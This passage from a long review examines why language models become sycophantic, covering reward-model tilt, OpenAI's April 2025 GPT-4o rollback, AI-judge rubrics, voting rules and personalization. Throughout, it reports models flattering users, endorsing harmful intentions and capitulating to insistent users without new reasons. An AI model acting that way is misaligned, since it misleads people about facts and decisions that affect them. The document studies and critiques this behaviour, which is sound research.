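So the reward was higher for correction on most prompts, and training on it need not raise agreement overall. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of 0.162 and the rest have a gap of −0.162. With a β of 10 and a starting rate of 30%, agreement would rise to 68% on the first group and fall to 8% on the second. The average would be 29%, so an evaluation that reported only the average would show almost no change. Real gaps differ in size, so the average could move either way. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues saw sycophancy rise in only some of their comparisons.

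Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts behavior. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a tilt toward agreement and fell on the others. Some match was almost inevitable, because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and pick the winning answers. The test does show that a tilt measured on scripted answers carries over to another model's unscripted answers. They also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterward, but one comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

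The 30–40% figure is uncertain because, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, instructions to support the user probably produce a more encouraging and assertive style, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the tilt may therefore reflect a preference for confident prose. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favorite color is blue.

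### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The effects of a change in the reward can reach the public, as they did with OpenAI's ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

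In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated April 29, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. These included better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

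When two reward signals point in opposite directions, a small change in their weights can determine whether training lowers or raises agreement. Suppose the primary reward scores agreement 0.2 lower than correction, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 0.3 higher. With weights of 70% and 30%, agreement's combined score is 0.05 lower than correction's, and training with a β of 10 reduces agreement from 30% to 21%. With equal weights, its combined score is 0.05 higher, and agreement rises from 30% to 41%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

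Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement is the most prone to sycophancy. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, said each change "may have played a part", and reported no test that removed only the thumbs signal. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode therefore supports the idea that user feedback can favor agreement, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that feedback or whether pooling ratings from people with different tastes contributed.

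OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

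An A/B test also pools tastes, so it can hide a minority's strong dislike of the extra praise. In its first account, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised to give users more ways to adjust the model and to put more weight on long-term satisfaction. In its second account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping the launch.

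### AI judges in place of raters

If human raters like agreement, developers could replace them with an AI judge that scores answers against written rules. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this approach. Cheng (2026) goes further in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, arguing that asking which answer is better will always let some preference for agreement into the data, because agreement tends to go along with perceived quality. Rules against specific faults, such as stating a falsehood, are supposed to avoid this because a judge can check each one separately. Cheng's paper offers a theory and predictions but no experiments.

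Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested whether AI judges can themselves introduce sycophancy. They started with 3,602 labels for values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with AI, and used a language model to search for those most likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. They kept 20, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, wrote a scoring rubric for each from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded it almost explicitly. The social harmony rubric, for example, favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

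Each value also had a suppressed rubric, which rewarded its opposite, such as blunt honesty in place of courtesy. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each of the 40 rubrics, plus one with a neutral judge. For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers, the judge scored each from 1 to 5, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers then gave every copy the same 3,328 test messages and measured how often it agreed when it should have objected. The table shows how much more often the copies trained on emphasized values wrongly agreed than those trained on suppressed ones.

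| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By step 250, the emphasized rubric had produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite for all 20 values. The difference was still growing when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show where it would have leveled off. At the end of training, the rates averaged 39.9% for emphasized values, 37.9% for the neutral judge and 36.9% for suppressed values. Supportiveness had the largest difference, at almost six percentage points.

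An AI judge can create the same kind of tilt as human raters, and training enlarges it in the same gradual way. This happens without pooling people's tastes, because each copy learned from one judge with one rubric. The effect is modest, though, given that the rubrics rewarded nearly opposite behavior. Emphasizing these values added only two points compared with a neutral judge.

The experiment also used only one small model and one training method, and the researchers deliberately chose values they expected to cause trouble. When they repeated it with 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as clinical precision and realistic expectations, reduced it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often it affects deployed systems.

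Many of these rubrics contained prohibitions as well as promoting positive values. This weakens a reply Cheng could make, that the rubrics differ from the proposal because the proposal was for prohibitions. Under the supportiveness rubric, for example, the judge had to penalize answers that "challenge the user's position", which directly rewarded agreement. The effect of a rule seems to depend more on what it forbids than on whether it is phrased as a prohibition.

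Sycophancy can also arise when no judge rewards it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published each stage of its training. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, told it in 11 ways that it was wrong, and counted how often it gave in. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

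Nearly half of those pairs came from a shortcut that needs no judge, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the full dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in to a mistaken user. But the large model gives in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one in the same test. Blank and colleagues conclude that the trained model learned this difference from weak signals spread across the whole dataset. A model trained on the shortcut pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were preferred.

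This makes it harder to infer from a model's sycophancy that its raters like flattery. It also complicates the case against AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped select some of the pairs in OLMo's dataset from many models' answers, and training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase. Another open model, Tülu 3, was trained on AI-judged pairs and became slightly less sycophantic at the same stage.

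### Penalizing agreement

Whatever the source of the tilt, developers can try to cancel it during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The right size is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that is negative, where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. When scores are constant within each group, λ is simply the gap, so 0.162 in the earlier example. Agreement would then stay at 30% instead of rising to 68%. The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't remove the flattery that was already there. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that do not raise agreement above its starting rate, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They have not tried it on a real model, though they cite earlier experiments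 by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The calculation assumes that developers can tell which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. But endorsement is often implicit, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a mildly supportive one. Suppose a detector misses one agreeing answer in five. Before training, it detects agreement in 24% of answers and misses it in 6%, and the other 70% are corrections. After training with a β of 10 and a penalty of 0.162, total agreement rises from 30% to 44%, and the detector misses more than half of it. Detected agreement falls from 24% to 19%, so a developer who relied on the detector would think the model had improved.

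OpenAI later used a remedy of this general type. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI does not say whether the grader used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the figures would miss any flattery that the grader cannot recognize.

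Removing the preference from inside the reward model has proved difficult. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and found that all the usual biases persisted. They compared each model's internal activations on examples with and without a trait, took the average difference as a direction, and deleted that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. It did not work well for sycophancy, which they think is too entangled with other features for one direction to capture.

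Intervening during training may work better. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied the kind of DPO training in which Blank and colleagues had found sycophancy without visible examples of it. They penalized the model for using its internal representation of agreement to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. The model could still recognize agreement, but could not prefer an answer because of it. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced sycophancy and preserved general capabilities without changing the preference data. Methods that altered only the data or the loss function failed.

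Such training can also change how the model represents agreement internally, so a detector fitted before training may stop working even though the model still contains the information. Fel and colleagues could recover it by fitting a new linear detector to the trained model.

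## Other voting rules for combining raters, and whether they reduce flattery

Developers can also change the rule that combines raters' choices. Of the café raters who ranked three answers, 55% put the validating one first, but the neutral one won under the Borda count because nobody ranked it last. Other rules would give different results for the same raters, but not always less flattering ones.

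### Rules that follow the majority

A maximal lottery starts from the majority margin for each pair of answers A and B, which is the share of raters who prefer A to B minus the share who prefer B to A. It then assigns each answer a probability so that, if one answer is drawn using these probabilities and another using any other set, raters will on average prefer the first at least as often as the second.

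A maximal lottery gives all the probability to an answer that beats every other answer head to head. The validating answer leads the neutral one by 10 percentage points and the challenging one by 35, so the lottery would always pick it.

If there is no such winner, the lottery splits the probability among several options. Among the 23 voters whose majorities formed a cycle, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets 64%, A gets 27% and C gets 9%.

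Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It uses a preference model to predict how often a random rater would prefer one answer to another. The language model plays a game against a rival, usually a copy of itself, and training rewards it for answers that raters would prefer to the rival's. The method doesn't use a reward model, which would give each answer a single score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the solution of this game is a maximal lottery if raters with no preference pick at random.

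They also compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which they trained to name a favorite color. Two of every five simulated raters ranked red over green over blue, and the rest ranked blue over red over green. The model trained with ordinary RLHF almost always said red, the Borda winner, while the one trained with self-play almost always said blue, the majority's favorite. When the researchers removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue. When the raters' preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model named each color about a third of the time, and the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary color. The experiment confirms the theory for one-word answers to a single prompt but does not show how well self-play would approximate a maximal lottery over long replies to millions of prompts.

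The color raters have the same structure as the café raters, with blue in place of validation, so following the majority would make the café model more flattering than ordinary RLHF does. The same holds for the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-way choice. Since 54.6% of them chose the validating assistant, it beats each of the others head to head whatever their second choices were. A maximal lottery would therefore always select it, while the Borda count might have selected the neutral one.

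If most raters prefer a correction, the effect is the opposite. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually preferred a correction to a convincing endorsement of a misconception, so a maximal lottery would give the correction all the probability on those prompts. In practice, Nash learning also penalizes moving away from the base policy, which makes these results less extreme.

Maximal lotteries also ignore exact copies of an answer, an advantage that has little to do with flattery. By contrast, a reworded neutral answer was enough to change the Borda winner in the café example. Halpern and colleagues caution that near-copies can still change a maximal lottery. They also describe a way to fix ordinary reward models by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors. If these weights treated the three kinds of café answer equally, the neutral one would keep its narrow lead however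 many copies the developer's model wrote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who want validation pretended to like the neutral answer least, its Borda total would fall from 1.25 to 0.70 and validation would win with 1.225. Under a maximal lottery, they would get validation by answering honestly.

Nash learning achieves Gölz and colleagues' lower limit on distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility. According to Halpern and colleagues, an equivalent guarantee holds when the model must stay near its base policy, if it is compared only with policies that move no further from that base. But a worst-case guarantee does not recover information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, where 60% mildly preferred validation and 40% strongly preferred the challenge, a maximal lottery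 would return validation every time, although the challenge had higher average utility.

### Rules that protect the worst-off

An egalitarian rule scores each answer by its value to the person or group who likes it least, then picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose each café rater values a first choice at 2, a second at 1 and a last at 0. The rule picks the neutral answer because every rater values it at 1 or more, while the validating and challenging answers are each worth 0 to at least one rater. A model that gave each of the three answers a third of the time would score equally well, because every rater would get an average of 1.

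MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, applies this rule to groups of raters. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as part of a wider effort to make training account for groups.

The effect of protecting the worst-off group depends on how developers group the raters. If they grouped raters by age and every age group had the same mix of tastes, each answer would get the same average rating in every group. The rule would then do nothing for the minority in each group who wanted a challenge. Grouping by taste would avoid this, but developers rarely know people's tastes in advance.

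The result also depends on the scores. The rule returns validation if the raters who rank it last are only slightly annoyed by it, while the 55% find a neutral list useless. Other egalitarian rules are less extreme. Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning, multiplies people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare favors the first because its product is higher.

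Ordinary preference data can't support such rules. The two populations below have exactly the same win rate for every pair of answers:

| Ranking, best to worst | Original café raters | Alternative raters |
|---|---|---|
| validating, neutral, challenging | 55% | 35% |
| neutral, validating, challenging | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| neutral, challenging, validating | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| challenging, neutral, validating | 20% | 0% |
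| challenging, validating, neutral | 0% | 20% |

The Borda count and the maximal lottery use only the pairwise win rates, so they give the same results for both populations. The worst-off rule gives different results for the two. Among the alternative raters, every answer is somebody's last choice, so the neutral answer loses its advantage.

A developer who collects one comparison from each rater could never tell which of the two populations produced the data. Asking each rater for two comparisons would help, because 55% of raters in the original population prefer validating responses to neutral ones and also neutral responses to challenging ones, compared with 35% in the alternative. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater reveal the whole mix of tastes. Response times might also help measure how strongly people feel.

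### Sets of reward models

Developers can also preserve the disagreement among raters instead of settling it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and weight each one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of reward models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 55% of raters prefer a validating response to a neutral one, reward models with 55% of the total weight should score the validating response higher.

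The method relies on the share of raters who chose each response, so it works best with several labels per pair. It does not need information about who the raters were or what groups they belonged to. Training adds one reward model at a time, each fitted to the disagreement that the earlier ones did not capture.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with complete data, but a small set can approximate one well. The number of reward models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the predicted shares. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also prove that removing the models that differ most from the population reduces accuracy only slightly. In their experiments, the trained sets matched raters' disagreements better than the best possible single reward model could.

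Developers can then use each reward model to train a separate language model, and they have to decide how to use the resulting language models. They can show users several answers side by side, merge the answers into one statement, or pick the model that best fits a user's declared preference. They can also pick a model at random according to the weights, which keeps the variety across the whole population.

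Random picking would give the café user validation some of the time, but the data do not determine how often. Both populations in the table are perfectly calibrated to the same win rates, yet a set of reward models resembling the original raters would produce the validating answer 55% of the time, and one resembling the alternative raters only 35%. Each user would also get whichever answer the draw selected, so Omar might be praised and Ruth challenged, and someone who asked twice might get both answers.

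Showing several answers together avoids that problem, and people often accept more than one. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three AI replies to a prompt was acceptable. Three participants judged each prompt, and for 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority. A system that kept only the most popular reply would discard the other acceptable ones.

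That 79% is weaker evidence about culture than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-accepted replies. The study shows that people will accept several answers when the form allows it, but keeping every acceptable answer would not remove flattery. If the café raters each accepted their top two answers, 67.5% would accept the validating one and 32.5% the challenging one.

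### Scoring the disagreement about each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a cheaper way to preserve some of the disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, uses the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model but returns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and

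P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some raters love and others hate should get a large σ.

Developers can use the method to check whether their raters want different things. On the HH-RLHF data, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the labels covered only helpfulness and 77% when they covered only harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of label without marking which was which, the share fell to 53%. A similar fall on prompts where users seek approval would suggest that raters disagreed about validation.

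Developers can also use the range to avoid divisive responses, by ranking each one on its score near the bottom of the range. The researchers tried this on jailbreaks, using the lowest 1% of the range. With this cautious ranking, a second version of the method, which does not assume a normal distribution, scored the harmful reply higher for 13.4% of prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same mixed labels. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's. Without the cautious ranking, it scored the harmful reply higher for 32.1% of prompts.

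With the 2, 1, 0 scoring, the lowest 1% of the café raters' scores are 0 for the validating answer, 1 for the neutral one and 0 for the challenging one, so the cautious ranking would choose the neutral answer. It marks down an unwelcome warning as much as unwelcome praise, and would not reduce flattery that almost everybody enjoys. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as independent, but people who love being challenged tend to dislike being praised. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test the method on sycophancy.

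### Giving the people affected a veto

The most direct test of whether a different voting rule reduces flattery also changes who votes. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* that models flatter partly because their answers take into account only the user, not the other people the user's decision affects. In the café case, those people might include a partner who shares the rent.

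Their method, PlurPO, works in four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads the user's prompt and names three people whom the advice could affect.
2. The model being trained writes ten candidate replies. Some are ordinary replies, some take the viewpoint of one of those people, and some respond to a version of the story retold from another person's point of view.
3. The frozen copy plays each of the three people and the user in turn, and decides whether that person would accept or veto each reply.
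4. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone accepted to replies that anyone vetoed.

No human rater takes part. A single veto marks a reply as worse, so a majority cannot outvote the person who would be hurt. The researchers chose to treat the other people's views as limits on what the model may say instead of averaging them. If the café raters each vetoed their last choice, only the neutral answer would remain.

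They trained four small open models and tested them on advice requests, statements of harmful intentions, and posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Averages across the models were as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap from how often humans endorse the user's action | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Stated intention to cause harm: model endorses it | 34.4% | 3.4% |
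| Poster whom Reddit judged to be wrong: model sides with the poster | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each party in turn: model sides with both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

On Qwen3-8B, the model studied most closely, no alternative did as well across all four tests. The alternatives included adding "Be critical" to the prompt, warning the model about sycophancy, and having it rewrite the user's story in the third person before replying. The training data made for Qwen3-8B also reduced flattery in a model four times as large.

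The vetoes were essential. Without them, training the model on its own choices between two candidate replies raised its endorsement rate for harmful intentions from 52.3% to 59.2%. Telling the model to consider the people affected, without any training, lowered the rate to 12.7%, and the full method lowered it to 2.8%.

The endorsement rate for general advice is harder to interpret because it counts only replies that explicitly endorse or criticize what the user did. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 82.6% to 48.6%, close to the human rate of 49.6%, but the number of replies that took an explicit position rose from 115 to 282 in 1,000. The rate fell because explicit criticisms rose from about 20 to 145, while explicit endorsements rose less, from about 95 to 137.

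The close match with humans also comes partly from tuning. The researchers adjusted their prompts and settings until the model's endorsement rate on a separate set of advice questions was near the human rate. Changing one setting moved the rate from 80% to 33%. They reused the chosen settings for the other three tests, so the improvement on those tests is better evidence for the method.

PlurPO also wrongly blamed more people in the Reddit posts than the alternatives did. With the original prompts, it failed completely on Llama 3.1 8B because the simulated people vetoed every reply, so the researchers had an AI coding tool rework the prompts. Simulated people may also reflect a model's stereotypes about what a mother-in-law or a landlord would object to.

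The experiment's main limitation is that it does not isolate the effect of the voting rule. PlurPO adds new voters, simulates their opinions and gives each a veto, and the researchers did not compare that veto with a majority vote or Borda count among the same simulated people. The experiment supports the idea that consulting people other than the user reduces flattery, but it does not show that replacing the Borda count with another rule would reduce flattery when the labels come from real raters.

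A voting rule that favors neutral answers can still leave a good deal of validation in place. For comparison, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B to take no position, and it took none in 96% of its replies to harmful intentions. But it accepted the user's framing and validated the user's feelings far more often than the PlurPO model did. When a user admitted cheating on a partner, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and said nothing about the cheating.

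### Disagreement that users can see

A system can represent many views across its users and still never disagree with any of them. A model that agrees with both supporters and opponents of a car ban, for example, represents both views equally overall. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that such a system fails at pluralism, because pluralism depends on how a conversation handles disagreement. They would still ask whether each user encounters a view other than their own, even under a better voting rule.

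They want models to acknowledge the limits of any view they express, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence, and change position only in response to reasons. In one of their examples, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user says "Just confirm I should do this", and the model agrees although the user has given no new information.

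To see how often this happens, they wrote 198 conversations in which a user expresses a debatable view and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73.2% of them. Independent coders judged that 18.4% of its changes of position rested on reasons and 49.1% were simple capitulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved toward the user's view in 81.4% of them, and 62.3% of its changes were capitulation.

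These rates come from conversations designed to apply pressure, so they don't show how often models give way in ordinary use. The coders also recorded capitulation whenever the reason for a change was unclear, as instructed. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving toward the user's view was sometimes right.

The researchers combine the three behaviors into a Pluralistic Repair Score between 0 and 1, and report an average of 0.21 for Claude. That figure does not fit their definition, because a conversation can score above zero only if the model's second reply acknowledges the limits of its view. This happened in 11.6% of cases, so the average over all the conversations could not exceed 0.116. The separate rates for the three behaviors are more useful than the combined score.

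A maximal lottery would show the café user only praise, whereas several answers side by side would show the disagreement, as long as they included the challenging one. But the researchers are mainly concerned with what happens when the user then objects, and a rule for ranking single replies doesn't address that.

Their standard also requires someone to decide which reasons count. A coder who accepted only published research would score a conversation differently from one who also accepted personal experience or religious conviction. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting separate scores for different standards.

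### Which preferences should count

All the rules so far take raters' choices, real or simulated, as given. Kazeev and Phan argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) that this is the wrong starting point, because people say they want accuracy and honesty but reward whatever feels right at the time. Better aggregation would only represent those momentary choices more faithfully. Kazeev and Phan add that majorities can hold harmful views, such as tolerance of bribery where corruption is common.

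They propose a minimum standard that no group's preferences could override. The model would aim for competence, meaning advice that works, while staying factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Developers would test a business plan by whether it leads to a viable business, not by whether the user enjoyed the reply. Local tastes would still determine language and manners, and guide advice wherever reasonable people differ, such as on how much to rely on family in old age.

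The café user would hear that five months of savings is probably too little, no matter how many raters preferred praise. The model also could not exaggerate the danger to make the user drop the plan. Kazeev and Phan see such exaggeration as the mirror image of sycophancy, because it deceives people for their own good rather than to win their approval. They therefore treat honesty as a fixed limit that good results cannot outweigh.

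The claim that feedback rewards the opposite of honesty is too harsh on raters. In the study cited for it, by Sharma and colleagues, raters also rewarded truthfulness. The labels reflect a taste for both agreement and truth, so a developer who discarded them would lose both.

The main objection is that choosing standards for people overrides their own judgment, and that a list written by researchers lacks the democratic legitimacy of a rule that counts everyone's preferences. Critics also see the proposed minimum as a product of Western thought presented as neutral. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often been wrong, and that feedback from whichever raters a company happened to hire is hardly democratic either. They concede that their standard comes from a particular tradition, but argue that it is distinctive because each part depends on something outside anyone's preferences, as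 accuracy depends on the facts.

That reply works better for some questions than for others. Whether the savings will last until the café makes money is a factual question, and the user's confidence doesn't change the answer. But whether the attempt is worth the risk depends on what the user wants from life. Kazeev and Phan accept that the user's goal should define success, so someone who would rather try and fail than never try isn't making a mistake the model must correct.

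Experts can also be wrong about an individual case. A model that follows the general rule about savings may not know that the user's family will cover the rent, just as a rater may not know this when labeling a stranger's prompt. If the model treats the user's objection as pressure, it will ignore information it needed, but if it accepts every such objection, it will be easily persuaded. Neither a fixed standard of honesty nor any of the voting rules settles how far to trust what users say about their own lives.

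## Training or adapting a model to each user

A voting rule that picks one answer for everybody will disappoint somebody. Omar, who would want to hear that the café will fail, loses under both the Borda count and a maximal lottery. Personalization, which means changing a model's responses for a particular user, could give Omar the challenge he wants without forcing it on Jan or Ruth.

### The case against outvoting people who want candor

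In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) supposes that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on their pooled labels makes the model direct with everyone, which serves the 40% poorly. People who differ from the majority in several ways at once fare worst. If preferences for directness, formality and length each split 60 to 40 independently, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea concludes that pooling serves an "average user" who may not exist.

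The argument seems stronger for candor than for style. Someone who dislikes long answers can ask for a shorter one, but someone who wanted criticism and got praise may not notice that anything is missing. When Ibrahim and colleagues had participants choose among three assistants, between a fifth and a quarter preferred the one that argued with them. Gârbacea answers the objection that current models already satisfy most people by arguing that satisfied users have no better-fitting assistant to compare with, and that overall satisfaction hides the people the model serves badly.

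Gârbacea also calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority tastes and leaves nobody else worse off. This claim is plausible for length and formality but doubtful for validation, because other people's labels can protect users from their own mistakes. A reward model for one user relies on that user's choices, often about their own prompts, so it loses much of the protection that independent raters provided in the earlier misconception example.

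### A reward model with a variable for the user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add one input to the usual reward model. The new input, z, is a list of numbers that stands for whatever makes this user's choices different from other people's. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B, given z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A, z) − r(B, z).

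Nobody observes z directly, so a second network, the encoder, takes a few of the user's past choices and produces a probability distribution over its possible values. Training adjusts both networks to predict each person's choices, with a penalty when the distribution strays far from a standard starting one. Developers can then train a language model that takes z as an input and answers each user differently. The method needs several labels from the same person, but no names, demographics or predefined groups of raters.

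Meta reward modeling, which has nothing to do with the company Meta, gives each user less to learn. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, score a response for user u as

r(response) = w₁φ₁(response) + w₂φ₂(response) + …

All users share the base functions φ, but each user has their own weights w. A new user starts with weights trained to be easy to adapt, and one or a few training steps on that user's own choices then adjust them. Two base functions worked about as well as more.

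Each new user's model therefore starts close to a common taste. If that taste favors agreement, Omar's model will start out favoring it too, and a handful of labels may not be enough to change that.

Personalization has produced only small gains with real raters so far. Cai and colleagues tested how well different methods predicted which reply a person preferred, using 1,287 PRISM participants with about six conversations each. An ordinary pooled reward model was right 64.4% of the time, variational preference learning 64.3%, and their own method, meta reward modeling, 65.3%. Their method scored 64.9% when built on the older underlying model that most of the competing methods used. On a dataset of Reddit summaries with 50 to 100 labels per person, the three methods scored 67.8%, 67.6% and 69.6%, respectively. Poddar and colleagues reported improvements of 10–25%, but on language tasks in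 which the users' preferences conflicted by design.

PRISM users may differ less than advocates of personalization expect, or their labels may be too few and too inconsistent to show the differences. Neither dataset measures users' taste for agreement separately, and that taste could be easier or harder to learn than their other preferences.

The new method was only about 38% accurate for the 10% of PRISM users it predicted worst, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that shortfall could be due to chance. If every user had ten test comparisons and the method were truly 65% accurate for all of them, the 10% of users with the lowest scores would still average about 37%.

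### When a user's labels cannot separate warmth from agreement

Suppose Mia cares only whether a reply is warm, and Tom cares only whether it agrees with him. Warmth adds 2 to Mia's score for a reply, and agreement adds 2 to Tom's. Each of them labels three pairs of replies, and in every pair one reply is warm and agrees while the other is cool and disagrees.

Both choose the first kind of reply 88% of the time, so each has a 68% chance of choosing it in all three pairs. If both do, their data are identical, and when the two tastes are equally common, a reward model can only average them, giving warmth and agreement a weight of 1 each.

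Mia and Tom now ask about opening a café. The language model can write a warm reply that endorses the plan or an equally warm one that advises against it. Mia has no preference between them, but the reward model scores the endorsement 1 point higher for her as well as for Tom, so training makes the language model flatter her too. If it endorsed the plan 30% of the time before training, it does so 54% of the time after training with an optimization pressure of 1, and 98% with a pressure of 5.

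More labels of the same kind would not help, because Mia and Tom would make each choice with the same probability. Telling them apart requires having them compare a warm correction with a cool endorsement. Mia would choose the correction 88% of the time and Tom 12%, so a user who chose it once would be 88% likely to have Mia's taste, and one who chose it twice would be 98% likely to.

Poddar and colleagues choose which comparisons to show a user so that fewer labels are needed, and their procedure could select such a pair if one were available. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained for warmth also tend to agree more, so developers would probably have to write these pairs deliberately. They would also need pairs in which the user is wrong. Otherwise, a third kind of user, who wants accuracy and happened to be right all three times, would give the same labels as Mia and Tom.

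### Profiles and memories

Many assistants personalize by adding a written profile or earlier conversations to the model's context, without using a separate reward for each user. This text usually describes the user's life, not how much disagreement the user wants, so the model has to infer that preference.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected such text from real users. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, asking about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The table shows how often the replies failed to suggest any fault, and how many percentage points that rate changed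 when the model also received a student's past conversations or a memory profile based on them.

| Model | No context | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
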